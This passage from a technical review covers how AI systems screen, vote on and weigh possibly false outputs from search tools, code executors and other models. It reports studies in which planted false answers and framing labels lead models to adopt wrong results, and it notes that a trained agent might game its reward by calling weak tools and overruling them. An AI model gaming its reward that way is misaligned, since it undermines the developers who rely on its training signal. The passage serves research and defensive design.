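| Passages | Without screening | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half falsified | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All falsified | 39.9 | 78.0 |

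With half the passages falsified, the screen recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. When all were falsified, it blocked the passages on every question, so the score of 78.0 mostly reflects what the receiver could answer without them. The screen also blocked the passages on 12.8% of the questions whose passages were all genuine. In a hand-labeled sample of 150 sentence pairs, the entailment model identified only 71% of those in which one sentence did not support the other.

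The test probably overstates how well the method works. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage separately, so the false versions were unlikely to agree. Real errors often agree, because websites copy from one another and many pages go out of date at the same time. Counting websites therefore helps only if their claims were researched independently, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that a falsehood repeated across sources can look trustworthy.

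### Repeated samples and confidence scores

A language model can answer the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. If the answers differ in meaning, at least some of them must be wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of error. They asked four open models trivia and science questions, and for each question took a model's standard answer and sampled 15 more. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. The table shows how well several methods separated wrong answers from right ones. Each score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5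 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own rating of whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Detector trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same detector, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

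Checking whether repeated answers agree was the best training-free method for catching errors that varied between samples. It was useless for self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time, because 16 identical answers contain no disagreement to detect. Within the Qwen and Llama model families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. So the better the provider, the larger the share of its remaining errors that repeated sampling will miss.

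These were 2024 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the exact figures won't carry over to newer ones, but the limitation applies to any provider that repeats its mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that having each specialist write more passages made little difference, probably because the passages were so alike. Repeating a database query is even less informative, because an API that ignores a misspelled filter will return the same wrong count on every call.

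Confidence scores have a similar weakness, since a provider can be confidently wrong. As the table shows, word probabilities were only slightly better than guessing on repeated errors, and sometimes worse. A detector that reads the model's internal activity does better, but companies don't usually give outside developers the access it needs.

The checker's confidence can also be useful. Of the claims that Jev labeled supported, 84.1% were. Using only its most confident verdicts raised this to 97.1%, but those covered just 35% of the claims, and the rest still needed another check. Do Rosario and Atef sent the claims Jev was unsure about to GPT-6 Astra, which cost two thirds less than using Astra for every claim. Sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well, so Jev's probability was not much help in finding its mistakes. Jev also gave ten wrong verdicts with a reported probability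 of exactly 0 or 1.

### Exact checks

Some errors need no judgment to detect. If a provider reports that 14% of 350 patients is 59, a one-line program can recompute the figure and get 49. When a code executor supplied planted errors, receiving models most often adopted those in which the number was off by less than a factor of two, and recomputation would catch these too. But it can't catch a mistake in the inputs. If the study actually had 530 patients, the program would still return 49, which is wrong.

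Range checks compare a value with what is possible. A blood potassium level of 45 millimoles per liter can't be right for a living patient and probably has a misplaced decimal point. A reading of 4.9 instead of 4.5 will pass, because both values are plausible. Unit checks convert quantities before comparing them, so that 0.5 grams matches 500 milligrams and a dose in micrograms isn't mistaken for one in milligrams. These checks take little compute, but someone has to write a rule for each field, and the provider has to return structured data or text from which software can reliably extract the numbers.

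Even a simple rule needs testing. Hobbs and Hinson's system includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In their test, it rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones, so almost four in five of its rejections were wrong. They don't explain these mistakes, but rounding is a likely cause. Seo and colleagues classify a similar case, where the document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000, as ambiguous. A rule with a sensible tolerance would accept that claim. Recomputing a sum is a safer check, because the stated and recomputed totals should match exactly or differ only by rounding.

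### When a screen is worth having

Removing a true item has a cost, because the receiver then has to answer without it. The break-even formula for providers can be extended to include this. With *b* as the receiver's unaided accuracy, *r* as the provider's accuracy, *o* as the override rate and *g* as the share of the receiver's errors that a correct item repairs, the gain with a screen is:

gain = *rh*(1 − *b*)*g* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)*bo*

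Based on the average values from the tests by Yang and colleagues, a search tool that is right 85% of the time would repair 335 answers and spoil 46 over 1,000 questions, for a net gain of 289. A screen that keeps 90% of true items and catches 80% of false ones would prevent 37 of the spoiled answers but lose 34 of the repairs. The net gain would be 292, almost the same as without the screen. With the rates of fast checker A, the net gain would be 283, slightly worse than with no screen.

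The same hypothetical screen would be more useful for a code executor with 85% accuracy, where it would raise the net gain from 82 to 104. The receivers in those tests solved most of the arithmetic unaided, so they lost little when a true result was missing. They depended much more on search, so every true item was valuable. A screen can therefore be strict when the provider mostly confirms what the receiver already knows, but it needs to reject few true items when the provider supplies facts the receiver couldn't otherwise get.

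This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad. If a spoiled answer does five times as much harm as a missed repair, preventing 37 spoiled answers is worth 185 repairs, and the search screen is clearly worthwhile. The formula also assumes that the checker is equally accurate on easy and hard questions, but its mistakes are likely to fall on the same hard questions as the provider's and the receiver's. For example, Jev and Astra were both wrong on about three times as many claims as they would have been if their errors were independent.

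Published rates are only a starting point for estimating *h* and *c*. A tester can run the screen on saved right and wrong outputs from the provider and count how many of each the screen passes. With 100 wrong outputs and a catch rate near 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If the provider is right 85% of the time, the tester needs roughly 670 outputs to get 100 wrong ones.

Once the system is in use, it's also worth reading a sample of the rejected items, sorted by subject and date. If a clinical-trial assistant's screen keeps rejecting trials that opened last month, it is probably treating missing evidence as evidence against them. The developer can then add a more current source or exempt recent items from that check.

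## Combine several providers and settle their disagreements

A screen checks one item at a time. When several providers answer the same question, comparing their answers can also help identify which ones are wrong. The comparison is less useful when the providers often make the same mistakes.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine answers is to take the most common one. Suppose three providers answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

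0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and eleven such providers would reach 98.8%.

Now suppose the three providers fail together on a tenth of cases, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated source. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 88.9% of the other cases. The majority is right on 96.6% of those, or about 87% of all cases. Adding more providers that fail on the same tenth could not raise accuracy above 90%.

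Voting also works poorly when some providers are much better than others. If three independent providers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the majority is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the best one alone. If the second is right only 75% of the time, the majority's accuracy drops to 88.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote was less accurate than the trio's best member, by 10 percentage points on hard exam questions and by 2 points on an easier mix.

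### How often different models make the same mistake

Two systems have correlated errors if they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. The correlation is 0.44 for the three providers that fail together on a tenth of cases.

Real language models come close to that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

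effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With *k* = 9 models, the result is 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar models could never raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be debatable, but Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes on a task with fixed answers.

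When models are wrong, they also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

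Newer results also show that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, it lowered the correlation by only about 0.05. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger reduction may do little. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation of these errors, then:

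share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Accepting a much weaker provider for the sake of variety is therefore usually a mistake.

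The next table compares majority votes with the best single model in each test. The first four rows come from Kohli's nine models and the last from 15 models in the Colombian study.

| Task | Majority vote (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Same task, different sentences (SNLI) | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Which explanation fits a story? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7 | 91.2 |
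| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| Colombian law | 84.3 | 90.5 |

The comparison somewhat favors the single models, because identifying the best one required the correct answers. On MNLI, the single models averaged only 67.5% accuracy, so voting is still better than picking one at random.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a better way to choose among their answers could raise accuracy considerably. No method that picks one of the providers' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. Chen shows that average correlation isn't enough to determine how often this happens. It also depends on the form of the question. At least one model got each graduate science question right when there were four options, but when Chen removed the options, every model was wrong on 10 of 79 questions. Testers should therefore count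 these joint failures directly, using questions in the form the system will handle.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

A vote can give more weight to better providers, but measuring their accuracy normally requires questions with known answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate error rates from patient records when the true answers are unavailable. The procedure usually starts by treating the majority answer to each question as correct. It scores every provider against these provisional answers, updates the answers with a vote that favors the better scorers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

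A simple case shows why agreement contains information about accuracy. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, each provider is equally accurate on both, and errors are unrelated. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are two providers' accuracies and *a*₁₂ is the share of cases on which they agree, then:

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*r*₁ − 1)(2*r*₂ − 1)

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, derive a more general version. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but a third provider makes the problem solvable:

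(2*r*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1)

Suppose providers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so provider 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for provider 2 and 70% for provider 3. It assumes that most providers are better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

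Under these assumptions, the best weight for each provider's vote is ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), where *r* is the provider's accuracy. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% give weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the two weaker providers can narrowly outvote the strongest when they agree. If the second provider's accuracy were 75%, its weight would be 1.10 and the strongest provider's vote would always decide the answer.

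The method can fail when providers share errors, because it can't distinguish agreement on a mistake from agreement on the truth. The three providers with 80% accuracy that fail together on a tenth of cases agree 82% of the time, so the formula estimates each one's accuracy at 90%. The estimates are even less accurate when providers copy the same source. If two providers with 80% accuracy always give the same answer because they use the same database, and an independent third provider is right 90% of the time, the formula estimates the accuracy of the two copies at 100% and that of the third provider at 74%.

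In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method was 1.3 points less accurate than a plain majority vote on MNLI and 0.8 points more accurate on AlphaNLI. Weights based on the correct answers also made almost no difference.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily correct the errors they share, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. In a simplified version of their example, about 60% of the models answer "no" when the truth is "no". When the truth is "yes", usually 90% answer "yes", but sometimes 90% answer "no". Each model is better than chance, but a method that assumes the models err independently will always be wrong when the truth is "yes" and 90% answer "no", even with unlimited models.

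Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore also estimate how strongly each pair of models tends to agree. With six models and 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled cases, this raised accuracy from the weighted vote's 82% to 90% for relevance, from 72% to 79% for toxic comments and from 61% to 68% for summaries. Kohli's simpler correction for correlation helped on one task but hurt on another, so any such method needs testing on labeled cases before use.

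Known logical relations between answers can also help reveal errors. For example, a tumor can't be both benign and malignant, so if one classifier reports benign and another reports malignant, at least one is wrong. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used such constraints in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* to estimate accuracies within a few percent of the truth on four datasets.

Even a flawed estimate can be better than treating one provider as the truth. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased the results, but less than assuming that one imperfect test was always right.

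### Learning which tool to trust in each case

A tool that is weaker on average may still be the right one to trust for a particular patient. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make this choice among six tools that score chest X-rays for a given disease. They measure the room for improvement as the gap in error between the best single tool and the best possible use of the tools in each case.

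This gap can exaggerate how much a real agent could gain by choosing between tools. When two tools disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so adding even a tool that guesses at random would improve the ideal chooser's score.

Their agent is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text. It calls some or all of the tools, reads their scores and gives its own probability that the patient has the disease. During training it made 16 attempts at each case, and attempts that earned higher rewards became more likely. Most of the reward was for an accurate probability, scored by the Brier formula. A smaller part concerned the majority of the tools it had called:

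- +0.1 if the agent was right and the majority was wrong
- −0.1 if the agent was wrong and the majority was right
- 0 otherwise

The agent also got 0.1 for using the required format. Cases where all six tools are right give it little practice in choosing between them, so Gan and colleagues trained it more often on cases where the tools disagreed, especially those with three right and three wrong.

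The agent trained on two collections of X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The table shows its results on new images from those two collections and from four others. The first two columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Accuracy, two training collections (%) | Accuracy, four other collections (%) | Accuracy, all six (%) | F1, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXzero, the best single tool on average | 75.5 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 51.0 |
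| Majority vote, ties count as "no" | 77.0 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 52.8 |
| Fixed weights (logistic regression) | 78.8 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 50.6 |
| Best tool for each disease | 80.3 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 51.8 |
| Trained agent | 83.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 57.8 |

The agent beat the best single tool by an average of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy and 6.8 points in F1. It beat majority voting by 4.6 and 5.0 points. Counting ties as "yes" lowered the vote's accuracy from 77.6% to 70.9%, so the tie rule is worth testing separately when the number of tools is even.

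Using fixed weights and choosing the best tool for each disease both beat the majority vote on the training collections but did much worse elsewhere. On a collection of pneumonia cases, choosing the best tool for the disease gave exactly the same scores as CheXagent, one of the six tools, and was right only 49.2% of the time. The majority vote was right 74.5% of the time and the agent 77.2%.

Tests on three of the collections suggest that comparing tools was important. When the agent could call only one tool, its accuracy was 70.3%, close to CheXagent's own. With three tools it reached 77.6%, and with six 77.8%. Dropping the extra training on disputed cases lowered accuracy by 2.2 points and F1 by 4.5, while dropping the reward for overruling the majority lowered them by 0.9 and 1.9. Gan and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. An agent might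 also exploit the overruling reward by calling weak tools and then overruling them.

Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, studied a smaller version of the problem with the same Qwen model and two tools that answer multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. During training, the researchers told the agent to trust either tool at random when the two disagreed, and gave it a point for each right answer. This let it learn which tool tends to be right on which kind of question. They divided 618 questions into three parts and tested the agent on each part after training it on the other two.

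The trained agent answered 73.8% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. Without training, the same model got 69.3% when it combined the tools' answers, slightly worse than Lingshu alone.

When the tools disagreed and one was right, the trained agent chose the right answer 63.8% of the time and the untrained one 54.0%. The published percentages imply 174 such conflicts, and always trusting Lingshu would have been right in about 56% of them. An ideal chooser would have answered about 82.5% of all questions correctly, so the agent closed less than a third of the gap. It chose correctly in 26 of 29 conflicts in one set of questions, but in only 67 of 119 in the largest set, which is not much better than guessing.

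Both results are more encouraging than Chen's tests of routers, which are programs that choose a model for each question. The best router Chen trained raised accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. One likely reason is that these routers were given only the question, while the X-ray agents could also compare the tools' answers.

### Labeled data and replaced tools

The methods differ in how much labeled data they need and how much work it takes to replace a provider.

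| Method | Labeled cases needed | After a provider is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None to run; a test set to check that it beats the best provider | Still works, but a weak replacement lowers accuracy |
| Weights estimated from agreement | None to run; a test set to detect shared errors | Collect new answers and estimate the weights again |
| Weights based on measured accuracy | A few hundred per provider | Measure the new provider and change its weight |
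| Weights fitted jointly, as in logistic regression | Enough to cover the common combinations of answers | Fit all the weights again |
| Learned choice | About 400 in the smaller X-ray study and up to about 19,000 in the larger one | Train the agent again, or at least retest it |

Neither X-ray study replaced a tool after training, and Gan and colleagues list their fixed set of tools as a limitation. A trained agent has learned the strengths and weaknesses of its original tools, so it may trust a replacement in cases where the new tool is weak. An update that keeps the tool's name is particularly risky because people may not realize that the agent needs retesting. Until the agent is retested, a majority vote is a reasonable fallback if the providers have similar accuracy.

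For a new system with few labeled cases, it makes sense to start with the best single provider and test whether a vote among several beats it. Training a selector to choose among providers is worthwhile when they often disagree, each is right in many of the disputes, and the set of providers is fairly stable.

### When to abstain or ask a person

Before treating a disagreement as a conflict, the system should check that the providers answered the same question. Two trial registries may report different numbers of patients because one counts those who enrolled and the other counts those who finished.

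If the conflict is real, whether to ask for a human review depends on how often the chosen answer is wrong in such cases and how much harm an error does. Suppose a wrong answer is as bad as having to do *H* human reviews, and the reviewer would get the answer right. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1/*H*.

In Kohli's main test, the majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time when the nine models disagreed and 9.1% of the time when they were unanimous. If preventing one error is worth ten reviews, a person should review any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so the system can accept the unanimous answers but not the disputed ones. If preventing one error is worth 20 reviews, the threshold is 5% and even unanimous answers need review. Where no reviewer is available, the system can abstain by telling the user that its sources disagree and showing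 each answer.

Reviewing every disagreement would have caught about 90% of the majority's errors in that test, but it would have sent 68% of the items to a person. A developer with less time for review could start with the closest votes, after checking on labeled cases that these are the least reliable.

The agreement cutoff needs to be set separately for each system. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) sampled models' answers to each graduate science question 50 times. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 28% of the time for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was instructed to reason step by step.

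Reviewing only disagreements misses the mistakes that all providers share, so people should also check a random sample of the answers on which all providers agree. For yes/no claims, Gorbett and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labels, which is to ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error. In their tests, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't expose the rest, because at least one model also rejects the true opposite.

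## Adjust how far the receiving model trusts what it is given

Some false items will get past any screen or vote, and the harm they do depends on how readily the receiving model repeats what it reads. This section calls that readiness "trust". Trust should depend on the provider's accuracy, but experiments show that it also changes with details unrelated to the truth, such as the heading above a passage.

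Developers can try to adjust how far the receiving model trusts what it is given by adding a sentence to the prompt, labelling each result, training the model further or changing its internal state. Any of these can also make the model reject correct output from other models and tools.

### Model-written and retrieved passages

Some systems give the receiving model both a retrieved passage and one that a language model wrote. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested which passage models follow when the two disagree. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage and a model-written passage of about the same length, in random order. The researchers kept only questions where one passage led the receiving model to the right answer and the other to a wrong one.

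On two sets of questions, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% and 95% of the time when the model-written passage was the good one, but only 18% and 19% of the time when the Wikipedia passage was. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern.

This preference was partly reasonable, since GPT-4's own passages were right in 59% of the conflicts in the first set and 72% in the second. But for the smaller Llama 2 model, the two kinds of passage were right about equally often in the first set, yet it still favored the model-written ones.

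Agreement with the receiver's memory doesn't explain its preference for the model-written passage. The researchers looked at questions where the Wikipedia passage was right and the two passages and the receiver's memory all gave different answers. On the first set of these questions, GPT-3.5 gave the model-written passage's answer 68% of the time, Wikipedia's 13% of the time and its own less than 1% of the time.

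Two other causes have better support. The model-written passages shared more words with the question, and the preference was generally stronger where this difference was larger. The model-written passages were also complete, while the Wikipedia passages were fixed-length pieces of longer articles. When the researchers cut longer model-written texts to the same length, GPT-3.5's preference for them fell from about 7:1 to about 3:1 in the first set, though it changed much less in the second. Splitting documents where a topic ends, instead of after a fixed number of words, may therefore reduce the preference for model-written text over retrieved text.

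These receivers are now several generations old. The closest later tests concern retrieval models, which select passages but don't answer questions. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) trained copies of one retriever on either human-written or model-written versions of the same collection, and each copy came to favor the kind of text it was trained on. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that relevance training made even retrievers with little or no prior preference favor model-written text. Making the model-written passages longer than the human ones weakened the preference but usually didn't remove it. If training creates these preferences, a developer can't assume that a new model has the same preferences as an old one.

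### Experts, institutions and repetition

In the radiology test by Roy and colleagues, models abandoned more correct answers when given a radiologist's finding than when given a tool's, but the two findings also differed in form. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) kept the form the same. They gave four models 300 yes/no questions from each of three sets and added a sentence reporting, for example, that nine domain experts had all answered "no". They chose at random, with equal odds, whether the reported answer would be right, so it gave no evidence about the correct answer.

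| Questions | Followed nine experts who were wrong (%) | Followed nine language models that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0 | 15.5 |
| Moral judgments | 63.9 | 38.7 |

Without any reported answers, the models got about 11% of the reading questions wrong. Wrong answers reported from nine language models raised that error rate by about 5 percentage points, while wrong answers reported from nine experts raised it by about 25. Nine friends of the user had about as much influence as nine language models.

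Bajaj and Tiganj also tested how receivers respond when an expert and a language model disagree. The receivers changed their original answers on only about 7% of the factual questions, but more than 90% of those changes were toward the expert. The experts were imaginary, so the results show the effect of the word "expert" and not a learned judgment of anyone's reliability. A provider whose report mentions unnamed experts could gain the same influence without being any more accurate.

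Institutions have a similar advantage. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. Each table came from an invented source. Eleven of the models favored both government agencies and newspapers over both named individuals and social media users.

Repetition reversed this order. When two social media users each supplied the same table, all 13 models favored their version over the government's, and the probability of an answer shifted by an average of 34 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice shifted it by nearly as much, 30 points, although it added no new source. But a single table with both users named in its heading shifted it by only 6 points, so the models responded mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of users behind it.

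Telling the receiving model to weigh the sources and ignore repetition reduced the problem, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. Search results often contain copies of one article, so it's safer to remove duplicates before the results reach the model and list all the sources above the remaining copy.

### The label around a passage

Developers often put a word such as "Reference" or "Example" in front of supplied text, mainly to keep the prompt tidy. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) found in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models* that the choice of word can matter a great deal. They took 500 difficult multiple-choice questions, put a sentence before each one that named a wrong option as the answer, and varied only the label on that sentence.

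| Model | Right with nothing added (%) | Adoption, no label (%) | Adoption, "Instruction:" (%) | Adoption, "Example:" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 72.4 | 95.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 44.6 | 74.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 32.0 |

GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 80.2% of the time with the label "Reference:". The rate for "Instruction:" may be high partly because an instruction that gives the answer as B can be read as a request to answer B. That wouldn't explain the gap between "Reference:" and "Example:", or why Llama's rate was highest, at 88.4%, with the meaningless label "Zorple:".

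The label's effect depends on the task. When Zhu and colleagues put the wrong answer in a short background passage, GPT-5.5 adopted it 39.4% of the time when the passage was labeled "Reference:" and 23.2% when it was labeled "Example:". On arithmetic word problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted the answer from a false earlier solution. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models almost never repeated a false number from a user's message, though they often repeated one from a code executor.

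Zhu and colleagues supplied only false answers. A model that treats the supplied text as an illustration would probably ignore true answers too, so labeling all provider output "Example:" would be a mistake. It is more practical to keep the label fixed while comparing providers, and to rerun the adoption test if someone changes it.

### A one-line warning about a broken calculator

The easiest way to lower trust is to tell the receiving model that the provider makes mistakes. Sun and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a deliberately broken calculator. They wrote 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave the model wrong results that had a changed digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. They warned the model that the tool could sometimes be wrong and asked it to verify the output.

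In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject each of 600 results, half of which were correct. The table gives their scores when they reasoned in writing before deciding.

| Model | Right answers despite a false result, no warning (%) | With warning (%) | Right accept/reject verdicts, no warning (%) | With warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 70 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 96 | 97 |
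| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 59 | 68 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 96 |

The warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 35 points when every result was false, but made its verdicts slightly worse when half of the results were correct. Sun and colleagues found that such warnings made the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, reject too many results instead of accepting too many. Most mistakes in models' written reasoning were rejections of correct results, often because the model had miscopied the problem.

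Two more elaborate warnings helped about as much as the simple one. One added a confidence score, and the other was a checklist that included the number's sign and size. Both had an unrealistic advantage, because Sun and colleagues calculated the score from the correct answer and based the checklist on the errors they had planted.

The simple warning did little to help the models catch natural errors. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 reasoned before judging the output of the household robot's object detector and movement planner, the warning raised or lowered their F1 scores by at most 2 points. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but a general warning gives it no new way to tell whether a blurry object is a tomato.

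### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues tested three more specific instructions on six models in 2026. "Compare" told the model to check the central claim against its prior knowledge and the task. If a result conflicted with that knowledge, "Verify" told the model to try a different follow-up query or check. "Disclose" told the model to report conflicting claims to the user and explain which one it used.

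The table shows accuracy when the provider's output was correct and adoption when it was false.

| Provider and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy (%) | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search, adoption (%) | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy (%) | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption (%) | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
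| Code executor, accuracy (%) | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code executor, adoption (%) | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

All three lowered adoption, but even the best left it at about 30% or more with every provider. "Compare" lowered it the most for search and sub-agents, though the accuracy rows show that it also made the models use less of the correct output.

Whether that cost is acceptable depends on how often the provider is wrong. Suppose an instruction lowers accuracy on correct output by *l* points and adoption of false output by *a* points. If every avoided adoption becomes a right answer, which is generous, the instruction raises overall accuracy only when:

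provider's error rate > *l* / (*l* + *a*)

On matched questions, "Compare" lost 3.3 points with search and lowered adoption by 5.3, so it would help only if more than 38% of the search results were false. For the sub-agent, the threshold is about 31%. "Verify" lost 0.1 points with search and lowered adoption by 4.0, so it would help if more than about 2% of the search results were false.

The averages again hide large differences between models. Qwen3-30B accounted for nearly all of the accuracy that "Compare" lost with search, falling from 90.7% to 71.5%. The false answer reached this model in 49% of the runs with false results, down from 90%, so it probably answered many questions from memory instead of searching. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of the code executor's errors from 60.4% to 31.3% but made no difference to Gemma-4-31B's. "Disclose" even raised Muse Glimmer-30B's adoption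 of the sub-agent's errors from 49.9% to 61.5%.

A model can check a claim against its memory only if it remembers the relevant material. For papers published after the models' training ended, "Compare" lowered adoption only from 58.2% to 54.1%. For well-known novels, it lowered adoption from 33.0% to 11.4%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct summaries from 60.0% to 49.5%.

"Verify" may be more useful in practice than these results suggest. Yang and colleagues altered every relevant search result, and repeated calls to the sub-agent returned the same summary, so a second check could never find the truth. A real search engine might return a better page on the second try. The test also doesn't fully measure "Disclose", which is mainly meant to warn the user, because it counts a false item as adopted even when the answer includes a warning.

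### Source and reliability labels

A provider can also label each result with its source or reliability. Yang and colleagues added such labels to the false search results and told the six models to consider them. Adoption averaged 75.4% without labels, 74.9% with a "high" reliability rating, 70.3% with a "low" rating and 71.5% with a numerical rating of 0.10. Adoption was similar whether the named source was Wikipedia (72.4%) or the social network X (71.1%). Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a statistically significant average effect.

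The models in Schuster's test responded more clearly to sources, probably because they had to choose between two claims. In Yang's test, all the relevant results supported the same false answer and had the same label, so a low rating gave the model a reason to doubt that answer but no alternative. This suggests that labels are most useful when results disagree.

Nobody should label everything "low" just to make the receiver cautious. Yang and colleagues didn't test these labels on correct results, so how much they would reduce accuracy is unknown. A label should also be based on evidence, such as the provider's measured accuracy on that kind of question.

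### Further training

Training could in principle teach a model when to resist a provider and when to rely on it. Yang and colleagues tried four training methods on three open models, using search questions. The first had the models imitate good answers based on correct results. The second added 64 examples in which a model resisted a false result. The third, preference training, showed the models pairs of answers to the same false result and favored the one that resisted it. The fourth, reinforcement learning, had the models produce their own answers, with both correct and false results in the context, and rewarded the right ones.

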